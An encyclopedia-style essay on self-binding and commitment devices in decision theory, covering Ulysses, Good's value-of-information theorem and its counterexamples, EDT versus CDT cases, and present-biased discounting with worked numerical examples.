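# When an agent has reason to bind itself or disable its own deliberation: commitment devices and self-modification in decision theory

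## What does it mean for an agent to bind itself or switch off its own deliberation?

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, an agent binds itself when it does something now that fixes, or makes much more likely, what it will do later. A commitment device is the arrangement it uses to do this, such as a locked savings account, a penalty for quitting, a deputy with standing orders, or a program that runs without further instructions. The literature on binding covers the exceptional cases where an agent has reason to restrict its options or its deliberation (weighing the reasons for and against the available acts at the time of choice). Normally, extra options should do no harm, because an agent can ignore those it does not want, and deliberation is how it usually finds the best one.

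The standard example of an agent binding itself comes from Homer. Odysseus, whom most philosophers call Ulysses, has to sail past the Sirens, whose song is deadly. In LibreTexts' *Book XII* of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns him of the danger and suggests wax for the crew's ears and, if he wants to listen, ropes for himself. He does want to listen, and in the Perseus Digital Library's text of the poem he orders his men to lash him to the mast and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and frowns at the men to let him go, but two of them add rope. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

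Ulysses gives up only the power to move and the authority to have his orders obeyed, and only for the length of the song. He keeps his hearing and his wishes, and he can still think up reasons to stay. The ropes and the standing order just prevent his conclusions from affecting where the ship goes.

The modern theory dates from the mid-1950s, when two economists arrived at the idea separately. Thomas Schelling wrote about bargainers who gain by being unable to concede, and Robert Strotz wrote about consumers who foresee that they will abandon their own plans. The social theorist Jon Elster then made self-binding a subject of its own in two books, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of the later book, states the thesis as "sometimes less is more" and grants that the opposite is true in most of everyday life. Elster (2000),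 in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, separates people's reasons for precommitment, his word for binding, from the devices they use, and notes that some things, such as anger, can be both. People bind themselves against anger, and they also commit themselves to anger to get their way. His earlier book treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but he now thinks that politicians mostly bind other people. He points out that Ulysses also bound others when he put wax in the rowers' ears, so strictly only the ropes were self-binding.

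### Expected utility and the decision tree

Whether binding pays depends on how the agent values its prospects. The usual measure is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome of an act, multiplied by its probability, and summed. An act that yields 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 7. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the general formula as

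EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

where a is the act, w runs over the ways things might turn out, u(w) is the value of w to the agent, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for a probability. Meacham leaves the placeholder open because the two main schools of decision theory fill it differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) puts in the agent's confidence in w given that it does a, so that the act counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) puts in, roughly, how likely w would be if the agent were to do a, so that only the effects of the act count.

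The two rules differ in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take a second box as well. The second box always holds $1,000. Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has $11,000, because the choice is strong evidence of what she predicted. Under CDT, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. The two rules agree when the agent's choice is evidence only about what it causes, as in the trees below.

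Meacham understands decision theory as an account of which acts an agent ought to perform, and he leaves open how the agent ought to reason its way to them. An agent that did the best act out of habit, or because it was following a fixed rule, would satisfy the theory without deliberating. So an agent that stops deliberating departs from expected utility only if it ends up performing a worse act.

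A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. It starts from a single point, splits into a branch for each available act, splits again wherever the agent will choose again or learn something, and ends in outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* draws the tree for Ulysses. In one branch, he is tied to the mast and sails straight home with some humiliation. In the other, he sails unrestrained and later chooses between staying with the Sirens and going home with his dignity intact. He most prefers the dignified return, but he predicts that he would choose to stay, so being tied to the mast is his best available option.

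### Five ways to bind

The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast remove an option, which is what commitment does on Elster's definition. According to *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007), Elster holds that an agent commits itself when it acts earlier to leave itself only some of the alternatives it would otherwise have had later. Binding itself must also be easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing unaided. Verbeek's modern Ulysses, who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens, could commit himself by taking another street.

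That definition leaves out a device that keeps every option open but changes the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who never manages to save for retirement and joins a scheme at work that deducts part of her pay, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still get at the money, but the treats she would spend it on are no longer worth the trouble. If she hates breaking promises, a promise to a worried friend could have the same effect. Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, cites a similar device from antiquity, the physician Galen's advice that a man trying to master his passions should find someone to point out his every error. The critic cannot stop him, but a lapse is less attractive when he knows somebody will mention it.

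An agent delegates by handing the decision to another person or to a fixed rule. Odysseus both removes options and delegates, since the rope would be of little use if his crew untied it on request. He orders them in advance to tie him tighter if he asks to be freed, so they know which of his later orders to disregard.

An agent can also refuse information. If Odysseus had put wax in his own ears, he would have needed no rope, because he would never have felt the pull of the song. He would also have missed hearing it. Wax prevents the change of mind instead of blocking its effects, as rope does.

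Last, an agent can change its own preferences, beliefs, dispositions or decision rule, which is called self-modification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice retells an extreme case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and staggers about inviting the robber to go ahead. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber does best to leave.

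A milder kind of self-modification may be very common. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, argues that a person who settles on a plan changes which options he will seriously consider later, and will not normally reconsider unless he learns something new. When he acts on the plan he does not deliberate, because he has already done so. By contrast, Ferrero argues in *Making Up One's Self* (2002) that a past decision determines what an agent does only if the agent renews it at the time of action and, if so, making a plan does not by itself bind anyone.

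Of these five, only changing oneself can stop deliberation outright, though it does not have to. An agent with new preferences may deliberate as much as before and reach different answers. An agent that removes an option or delegates a decision may go on deliberating, but the result has no effect on the matter it has given up. With a changed payoff or missing information, deliberation still determines what the agent does, but it uses different inputs.

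The difference matters when the binding turns out to be a mistake. A saver who faces a penalty can pay it and leave the arrangement. Odysseus, tied to the mast, could notice that the ship was heading for a rock but could do nothing about it. The man on Parfit's drug might not notice that anything was wrong.

### Extra acts or extra resolve

Meacham separates two things that people might mean by the ability to bind oneself. One is having extra acts available. He forms the "binding closure" of a decision tree by adding to each choice point one new act for every complete strategy, meaning every rule that assigns an act to each choice the agent could face. Each new act leads directly to the outcome that following its strategy from that point would have produced. He also allows for partial binding, which settles some later choices and leaves others open. A partially binding act removes the branches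 that conflict with the agent's instructions to itself.

The other possible meaning is extra resolve. The decision tree stays the same, and the agent carries out whatever it planned.

Extra acts and extra resolve are easy to confuse, but Meacham gives an argument for distinguishing them. Extra acts can improve the outcome for an agent that always maximises expected utility, because skipping deliberation can itself be the best available act. Extra resolve cannot help that agent. If it plans to do what maximises expected utility at each point, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the extra resolve. If it plans to do something else and carries out the plan, it no longer always maximises expected utility.

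He concedes that one could model an iron will as an extra act, in which the decision itself removes a later option. Verbeek discusses a theory of this sort by Scott Shapiro, on which a genuine decision to go home removes the option of entering the bar. Verbeek's objection seems strong. If decisions had that power, nobody who had genuinely decided anything could be weak-willed. The theory would also explain why Ulysses *cannot* enter the bar, when the puzzle was why he *should not*.

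### One tree, three choosers

Suppose an agent can leave now with 5 or go on to a second choice, between an act worth 10 and an act worth 0. These figures, and all those below, measure value as the agent sees it at the start. By the time of the second choice, the agent will prefer the act worth 0.

This is a preference shift, a foreseeable change in what the agent wants, which Verbeek distinguishes from weakness of will. A weak-willed Ulysses enters the bar while judging that he should go home, whereas a Ulysses whose preferences have shifted enters because he now judges the bar to be better. On the standard theory, the Ulysses with shifted preferences is acting rationally.

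| Chooser | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on, then changes its mind | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Leaves at once | 5 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind at a cost of 1 | Binds, goes on, does the act worth 10 | 9 |
| Resolute | Goes on and keeps to its plan | 10 |

The naive chooser treats every path through the tree as open to it. It compares 5, 10 and 0, sets off towards the 10, and arrives at the second choice wanting something else. The sophisticated chooser reasons backwards. It predicts what it would do at the second choice, sees that going on would lead to 0, and takes the 5. If it has a device that forces the act worth 10 but lowers the payoff by 1, it compares 9 with 5 and uses the device. The resolute chooser plans for the 10 and then carries out the plan, even though by then it prefers something else.

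Binding raises the sophisticated chooser's payoff from 5 to 10 before subtracting the price of the device, so it would pay up to 5. At a price of 1, it gains 4. The limit is 5 because the chooser can take the exit instead of binding. Without an exit, the alternative to binding would be 0, and the device would be worth up to 10. If binding were free, as in Meacham's enlarged tree, the sophisticated chooser would get 10 and match the resolute one without ever acting against its preferences. The naive chooser would not buy the device at any price, because it expects to get 10 without it. In fact, at a price of 1, the device would have raised its payoff from 0 to 9.

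Few agents are certain that they will change their minds. Let p be the probability that the sophisticated chooser assigns to the shift. Going on without binding is worth 10(1 − p). At p = 0.3 that is 7, so binding is worth at most 3. Below p = 0.1, a device that costs 1 is not worth buying. From p = 0.5 upwards, leaving is at least as good as going on unbound, so the value of binding stays at 5.

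The last row of the table is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory asks what it could mean to choose against one's all-things-considered preferences in order to follow an earlier plan. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, the values assigned to the outcomes should reflect that, and the agent may then not prefer the act worth 0 after all. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may not regard the later point as a real choice. It also says that their advice does not fit Ulysses, because his attitudes change.

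Whether an agent can keep to a plan by resolve alone depends partly on what a preference is. Verbeek attributes to Elster the view that preferring one thing to another is simply choosing it when offered both. On that view, there can be no resolute chooser, who follows a plan against its later preference, because whatever the agent chose later would show what it then preferred. An agent that foresees a shift in its preferences would therefore have to use a commitment device. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, takes preferences to be comparative evaluations, which a person's choices may or may not reveal. An agent could then evaluate one act more highly and still do the other because it had planned to.

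That makes resolute choice possible, but not necessarily rational. If it is also rational, Andreou suggests, then paying for a device may be a needlessly roundabout way to get what resolve would provide for free, and only irrationally irresolute agents would need one. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) starts from the same thought, that an agent seems to do better by her own standards if she resists temptation without paying to commit herself. In the tree above, she would do better by 1 if there is a device to buy, and by 5 if there is none.

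## When does an agent have no reason to give up options, information or thought?

The device in that tree was worth buying only because the agent's preferences were going to change. An agent with stable preferences would go on, choose the act worth 10 and keep its money. More generally, an agent never gains by dropping an option or refusing information if it acts alone, maximises expected utility, keeps the same preferences throughout, revises its beliefs correctly, and can look and think without using time or other resources.

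This is nearly trivial for options. For such an agent, a menu is worth as much as the best act on it, and removing acts can't raise that maximum. If the menu holds acts worth 5, 7 and 10, removing the 5 or the 7 leaves its value at 10, while removing the 10 lowers it to 7.

### Good's theorem

Information is a harder case because it can mislead. The usual reference on its value is a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but the idea is older. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits a version to L. J. Savage's 1954 textbook and traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

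Suppose an agent must choose one act, but can first learn for free which of several mutually exclusive results an experiment had. According to Good's theorem, learning the result and then choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. It has more if some result that the agent thinks possible would give another act higher expected utility than the one it would choose now.

For the proof, let p stand for a result, cr(p) for its probability, and EU(a | p) for the expected utility of act a given that result. The agent updates by conditioning, which means that on learning p it adopts the probabilities it already had given p. The two plans are then worth:

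- choosing now: max over a of Σ cr(p) · EU(a | p)
- learning first: Σ cr(p) · max over a of EU(a | p)

Let a* be the act that looks best now. Given any particular result, the best act for that result is at least as good as a*, since a* is still available. Weighting these comparisons by cr(p) and adding them up shows that the second line, the expected maximum, is at least as large as the first, the maximum of the expectations.

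Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates this with a bet that wins or loses $1 on a horse, Red Rum. Suppose a tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the agent gives the horse a 0.8 chance of winning after a favourable forecast and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. The overall chance is 0.55, so betting now is worth 10 cents. An agent that listens first will bet only if the forecast is favourable, and will then expect to win 60 cents. That averages 30 cents across the two forecasts, so the tip is worth 20 cents. If the 0.3 were 0.6, the agent would bet whatever it heard, and the tip would be worth nothing but would do no harm.

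The guarantee covers only expectations. With the original figures, the agent stays out and the horse wins anyway 15 per cent of the time. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to experiences that shift some probabilities without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth in poor light.

### Thinking as a free experiment

An ideal Bayesian agent has nothing to learn by thinking, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Deliberation looks like an experiment whose result is a conclusion, but only an agent that falls short of this ideal, such as one that has to work out a sum, could learn from it.

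Skyrms gets round this by saying nothing about what kind of fact the agent learns. He requires only a condition he calls M, on what it expects of its own later opinions:

Pr(q | my final probability for q will be r) = r

An agent that satisfies M trusts the conclusions its thinking will reach. Its present probability is then the average of the probabilities it might end up with, which is enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose someone offers it $5 against $1 that the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. Knowing nothing about the digit, the agent gives this a probability of 0.1, values the bet at minus 40 cents and declines. If it can work out the digit for free, it will bet only if the digit is a 7, so the calculation is worth a 0.1 chance of $5, or 50 cents. M doesn't specify where the 0.1 should come from. This is a gap because an agent that is unsure of arithmetic cannot be coherent in the full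 Bayesian sense.

The whole process of deliberation must also be free, and it may not be even if each step is. Skyrms describes a demon who is good at predicting an agent's choice between two boxes and has put money in the box she expects it not to choose. If she expected it to choose B, she put $1,000 in A. If she expected it to choose A, she put $1,100 in B. She also boils anyone who decides by tossing a coin. If the agent thinks both predictions are equally likely, A is worth $500 and B is worth $550, so it leans towards B. But leaning towards B is a sign that the demon foresaw B and filled A, so it leans back. An agent that keeps taking in this free information may never choose, and then it gets nothing. Skyrms concludes that CDT can recommend deciding at once. He calls it a kind of fallacy of composition to infer that one should always think further because each further thought has value.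 One remedy is to fix a time limit in advance, which is a modest form of binding.

### What the theorem assumes

If an assumption behind Good's theorem fails, an agent can have a reason to bind itself. Skyrms identifies several of these assumptions. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel only until she learned who did it, and so has a reason not to find out.

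| Assumption | A case where it fails | Reason to bind |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will want the same things later | A saver who will come to prefer spending | To protect present aims from later ones |
| It will remember, and update correctly | A witness who will forget how a coin landed | To act on knowledge while it lasts |
| It will judge and choose well by its later beliefs | Someone who reliably picks the worst act | To keep a poor judge from deciding |
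| Looking and thinking are free | The spoiled novel; endless deliberation | To avoid the cost |
| Nobody reacts to its options or its knowledge | An opponent who yields only to someone with no choice | To change what others do |
| It can tell exactly what it has learned | A glance at a clock without marks | To avoid acting on a misleading glance |
| Its probabilities are precise | A fair coin linked to an obscure claim | To keep a bet that will later look too uncertain |
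| It goes by expected utility alone | An agent averse to spread-out outcomes | To keep a gamble it likes as a whole |
| Its choice is no evidence about what it is betting on, or it counts only effects | A look inside Newcomb's box | To choose before the news changes which act looks best |

Shifting preferences, poor later judgement and other people's reactions are each large subjects. The remaining failures mostly concern information.

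### Expecting to mishandle the evidence

Meacham describes an agent that knows a coin landed heads and knows it will have forgotten this by the time it can bet. Suppose tomorrow's bet wins $10 on heads and loses $12 on tails. Today the agent values the bet at $10. Tomorrow it will think heads and tails equally likely, value the bet at minus $1 and decline, so today it should pay up to $10 for a device that places the bet. Meacham does not count this against the agent's decision rule, because the later mistake comes from faulty beliefs, which no decision rule can make up for.

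Updating can also go wrong when the agent forgets nothing. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Skyrms reads the story of Ulysses in the same way. Ulysses thinks the Sirens can cloud his mind so that he gives the danger of the rocks a probability below 0.1. But his current probability for the danger, conditional on his coming to think that, is above 0.1. So M fails, and he has reason to keep out the song or, failing that, to make sure he cannot act on it. On this reading, the ropes guard him against a false belief rather than a new desire, as the more familiar reading has it.

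According to standard theory, an agent should listen even to a source that is probably biased, because an agent that knows how biased the source is can correct for it. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, thinks this advice is wrong. The theorem does seem to require a strong assumption here, that the agent will correct by exactly the right amount and knows this in advance.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which the agent makes no mistake. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no marks, and a glance narrows the hand down to its true position and the one on either side. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Before looking, the agent should buy neither. Suppose it looks and the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions, 52 and 54, are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. If the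 hand is at an even position, the agent loses by betting on odd. It can work out beforehand that looking will cost it 60 cents, but it cannot correct for this afterwards, because it does not know which three positions its evidence has left open.

One reply is that an agent can always tell what its evidence is, but epistemologists dispute this. Another is that a glance leaves most of the agent's confidence on the middle position, perhaps 0.8 with 0.1 on either side, in which case looking would help. Ahmed and Salow grant this, but show that at suitable prices the problem returns whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 0.25. The case depends on fine details of perception, but it is enough for their purpose, which is to challenge the idea that free looking is *obviously* good.

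### Probabilities that widen

Some philosophers think that an agent with very little evidence about a claim should give it a range of probabilities rather than a single probability. New information can then widen the range, an effect called dilation. For example, an agent might give an obscure claim a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses an unrelated fair coin out of sight and offers to reveal whether the coin and the claim match, meaning that either the coin is heads and the claim is true, or the coin is tails and the claim is false. If they match, heads is exactly as probable as the claim being true, and if they don't, it is exactly as probable as the claim being false. Either way, the agent's probability for heads goes from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

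Now suppose the agent is offered a bet that wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the news, the bet's expected value is 10 cents. Afterwards, it ranges from minus 78 cents to plus 98 cents. An agent that judges acts by their lowest expected value will then decline the bet. It should therefore pay up to 10 cents to avoid the news, or bind itself to the bet before hearing it.

No single probability in the range supports refusing the news. An agent with a definite 0.9 for the claim would bet if the two matched, decline if they did not, and expect 49 cents. The harm comes from the cautious rule the agent uses to choose after hearing the news. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision rules available, though they add that much depends on how the agent handles a sequence of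 choices. Ahmed and Salow accept that some rules may preserve a weaker version of the theorem.

### Aversion to risk

In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent can care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as their average. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r(p) of the probability p of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p. An agent with r(p) = p² is cautious, and an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

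Ahmed and Salow use gambles from the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. The safe gamble pays $1 million on every number. The risky one pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. The risky gamble then has an expected utility of 1.09, compared with 1 for the safe one. Under r(p) = p², the risky gamble is worth only 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 and the safe one is still worth 1, so the cautious agent chooses the safe one.

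Suppose the agent can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is, the gambles pay the same. If it is not, the risky gamble offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which even this agent values at about 1.65, so it will take that gamble. Looking first therefore amounts to accepting the risky gamble as a whole, which the agent has just turned down. By its present standards, the agent does better not to look.

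Critics object that somebody could charge the agent to withhold information, and that a rational agent would not pay for this when it could have had the safe gamble for free. Ahmed and Salow collect the replies. One is that people selling silence do not exist or could be avoided. Another is that the agent never really had the option of looking and then playing safe, because it knew it would not play safe once it had looked. A resolute chooser, however, could do both. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, goes further and holds that rationality applies to decisions at a moment and never to a sequence of them, so a predictable loss over time does not show that an agent is irrational.

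Buchak argues that refusing free evidence need not be absurd, because evidence that does not settle a question may push the agent further from the truth. Ahmed and Salow set out this argument without endorsing it. Expected-utility theory implies that the likely benefit of the evidence always outweighs that risk, but a risk-averse agent disputes this. On this view, calling the refusal absurd assumes that the risk-averse agent is wrong.

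Ahmed and Salow argue that it is always worth making one's *act* depend on the answer to a question when doing so is free, even if the agent never learns the answer. Every side can accept this. A machine that could register whether the clock's hand was at an odd or an even position would buy the right bet every time, for a profit of 40 cents. Choosing how to program it cannot leave the agent worse off in expectation, because one possible program does the same thing whatever the answer, and extra options do no harm. So an agent can have reason both to refuse information and to delegate the decision to a rule that uses it.

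### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes a case in which free information hurts an agent that follows EDT. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

If she announces a win, an EDT agent expects $1 from a bet on the Yankees and $2 from a bet on the Red Sox. If she announces a loss, it expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. Either way it bets on the Red Sox, which is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1, or minus 70 cents a game. Over the ten games in Meacham's version, the agent expects to lose $7. A CDT agent ignores the announcements because they do not change the effect of either bet. It bets on the Yankees every time and expects to win $7.

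The CDT result assumes that the agent has no opinion about which bet it will place, as Arntzenius says in a footnote. If the agent were sure it would back the Yankees and then heard that it would lose the bet, it would conclude that the Red Sox were going to win, and CDT would favour switching.

Before the announcement, EDT also favours the Yankees, because the agent's choice of bet is not yet evidence about the game. Once the agent has heard that it will win, betting on the Red Sox becomes conclusive evidence that the Red Sox will win. An EDT agent that can bind itself will therefore do so before the predictor speaks, and by its own reckoning this is worth up to $1.40 a game, or $14 for the series. Earplugs that blocked out the announcement would be worth the same. In a parallel case from Skyrms, an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem refuses a free look in the closed box. It would take both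 boxes whatever it saw, and that would be strong evidence that the box was empty.

Arntzenius thinks this shows a defect in EDT. He argues that one should surely take advice from a friend with the same values and better information, even if the friend could not give reasons, and that one's later self, after the announcement, is such a friend. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are less troubled by a case like Skyrms's, in which an EDT agent pays $1 not to learn what is in the box, because the payment at least stops a later self from making what now looks like the wrong choice.

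Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is worse for EDT. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it fell tails. He sees a light up to two times, with his memory wiped in between. The light is red nine times in ten after tails and one time in ten after heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make every later light red. Under EDT he pays, because rigging the light makes red weaker evidence of tails and so leaves him less confident that he will be tortured. Nothing he does later depends on whether he pays, so no future choice could justify the expense. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the argument fails on one minority view of how such an agent should interpret the light.

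Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, object that the baseball example is subtly incoherent. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports a further reply from Ahmed, that a choice should be judged by what the agent's evidence makes foreseeable when it chooses. An agent that knows it will win foreseeably does better by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz answers that judging choices this way presupposes EDT.

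Another defence of a decision rule is that its bad results affect only agents that cannot bind themselves. Meacham finds this idea in work by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and rejects it. The defence would cover EDT's losses in the baseball case, but not CDT's losses in a Newcomb problem where the predictor acted before the agent was born, because even an agent able to bind itself could not have done so in time.

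Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) discusses a related case by Ian Wells, in which an EDT agent pays to bind itself and ends up poorer than a CDT agent. Ahmed calls the comparison unfair because the two agents expect different things of their later selves and so do not start from the same position. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one agent expects a full box and the other an empty one. That seems right, so a defender of EDT who relies on Ahmed's reply can no longer cite the greater wealth of one-boxers in support of EDT.

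Information may also harm an agent that follows CDT. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds under CDT, but Schwarz doubts the proof and offers a counterexample. An agent can look out of the window to see whether it is raining, and then takes either a black box or a white one. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. At even odds, a CDT agent that doesn't look takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents by its earlier odds. By those odds, it would do better not to look.

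## When should an agent bind itself against what it will want later?

An agent whose preferences will change can have reason to distrust its later choices, even if it knows exactly what will happen. Shefrin (2025), reviewing economists' work on changing preferences, gives the example of people who put off until tomorrow what they could do today, then put it off again when tomorrow comes. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Their models of it can be used to work out how much an agent gains by binding itself and when the drawbacks of binding outweigh its benefits.

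### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over time. Nothing ever surprises him. At time τ he picks the consumption plan C(t) that maximises

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where u is the value of what he consumes at time t, and λ is a discount function, a weight that depends only on how far t is from the present. In his best plan, one extra unit has the same weighted value at every date. Otherwise he could gain by moving a unit from one date to another.

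An agent's preferences between dates can change just because time passes. Strotz may care about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason will count for as much in August as in January. But if he discounts the champagne because it is months away, its weight will rise as the day gets closer. If the weights of near and distant dates change at different rates, the plan that looked best in January will not look best in June, even though he has learned nothing new and enjoys champagne as much as ever.

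Only an exponential discount function, λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, avoids this. Each year of delay then shrinks value by the same proportion, so the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as they approach. A consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide his goods between 1957 and 1958 will still want the same division in 1957. Strotz thought that most people are born with a different function, which overvalues the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to behave as if they discounted at a constant rate.

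A consumer who does not notice the problem becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. One who notices it can precommit, or settle for the best plan he will actually carry out, as the sophisticated chooser does without a commitment device. Strotz's examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. He also took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although nine would have let him earn interest.

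### What binding is worth

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, note that most current models use a simpler rule than Strotz's, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. At time t the agent maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything after the present. The weights, starting with the present, are therefore 1, βδ, βδ² and βδ³, as Maxted lists them. The agent discounts by βδ between now and the next period, but by δ between any two neighbouring future periods. When β is 1 this difference disappears, and the agent is as consistent as Strotz's consumer with a constant k.

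Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the agent will choose tomorrow between a reward of 6 that day and a reward of 10 the day after. Today both rewards are in the future, so the agent halves them to 3 and 5 and prefers to wait for the 10. Tomorrow the 6 will be immediate and count in full, while the 10 will still be worth only 5, so the agent will take the 6. A device that makes it wait raises what it expects to get, as valued today, from 3 to 5. It should pay up to 2 for the device now, or agree to a bill of up to 4 that arrives later, since it halves later costs as well.

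A fine could also stop the agent from taking the early reward. Tomorrow the agent will gain only 1 by taking it, so an immediate fine of just over 1 will be enough. If the fine arrives a day late, the agent will halve it too, so the fine must be more than 2.

Longer sequences of choices can magnify the loss. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold retells an example by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which a film-goer must give up one of four Saturdays to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and she gives double weight to the film showing that night. Her best plan is to miss the first film. But on the first Saturday, she counts missing that night's film as a loss of 6 and missing the next week's as a loss of 5, so she goes out and plans to write the following week. She puts the report off again on the second Saturday,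 when the losses are 10 and 8, and on the third, when they are 16 and 13, so she misses the best film.

If she foresees her own bias, she can reason backwards. She would not write the report in the third week, so in the second week she will see that waiting means missing the film worth 13, and she will write it then. Knowing this, she goes to the cinema in the first week and misses the film worth 5 in the second. If she had bound herself beforehand to the first Saturday, she would have missed only the film worth 3. A commitment device would thus leave the naive film-goer better off by 10 and the sophisticated one by 2.

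However, foresight does not always reduce the loss. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by 90 per cent a day for ten days, and the agent can take it once, on any day. On the second-to-last day, an agent with β at 0.5 would rather take the prize than wait a day for 1.9 times as much. A sophisticated agent foresees this a day earlier and expects only one more day's growth from waiting, so it would take the prize that day instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so it takes the 1 at the start. A naive agent expects to hold out for the full 613, so it waits until the second-to-last day and gets 323.

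Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this reversal is general. They model a task as a network of possible steps, each with a cost or a reward, and multiply the cost or reward of the current step by a factor b, which would be 2 in the examples above. When the agent tries to finish a task at the lowest total cost, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the minimum, while a naive agent's cost can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. When the agent collects rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best total, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share. Sophisticated agents collecting rewards therefore have the most to gain from commitment devices. Removing even a small fraction of the possible steps in advance can greatly improve their worst case.

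An agent may also misjudge the size of its own bias. Kleinberg and colleagues find that, for tasks with costs, overestimating the bias is much safer than underestimating it. An agent that believes its bias factor is b′ when the true factor is smaller incurs at most b′ times the minimum cost, but one that underestimates its bias can do as badly as an agent that thinks it has none.

### Emergencies and the cost of rigidity

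A lock that keeps an agent from giving in to temptation also keeps it from changing course for a good reason. In the earlier choice between 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, suppose that with probability p an emergency will make the early reward worth 12. Without a lock, the agent will take the early reward either way, which it values today at 3(1 − p) + 6p, or 3 + 3p. With the lock, it will always get the later reward, worth 5 today. Binding is therefore better only if p is below 2/3. If using the lock reduces today's value by 1, binding is better only if p is below 1/3.

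Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities they will have. The same uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

The agent may be able to do better than either a lock or complete freedom.

| Arrangement | Value today if no emergency | Value today if emergency | Expected value today |
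|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3p |
| Lock | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine of just over 1 for taking the early reward | 5 | just under 5.5 | about 5 + 0.5p |
| Deputy who releases the early reward only in an emergency | 5 | 6 | 5 + p |

The deputy is the best of these, but only if he can check whether there is an emergency, because tomorrow the agent will have a motive to invent one. When nobody else can check, the fine can partly replace him. It is large enough to deter the agent on an ordinary day and small enough that the agent will still pay when it really needs the money. The fine is wasteful because the agent pays it in exactly the cases where it was right to take the reward.

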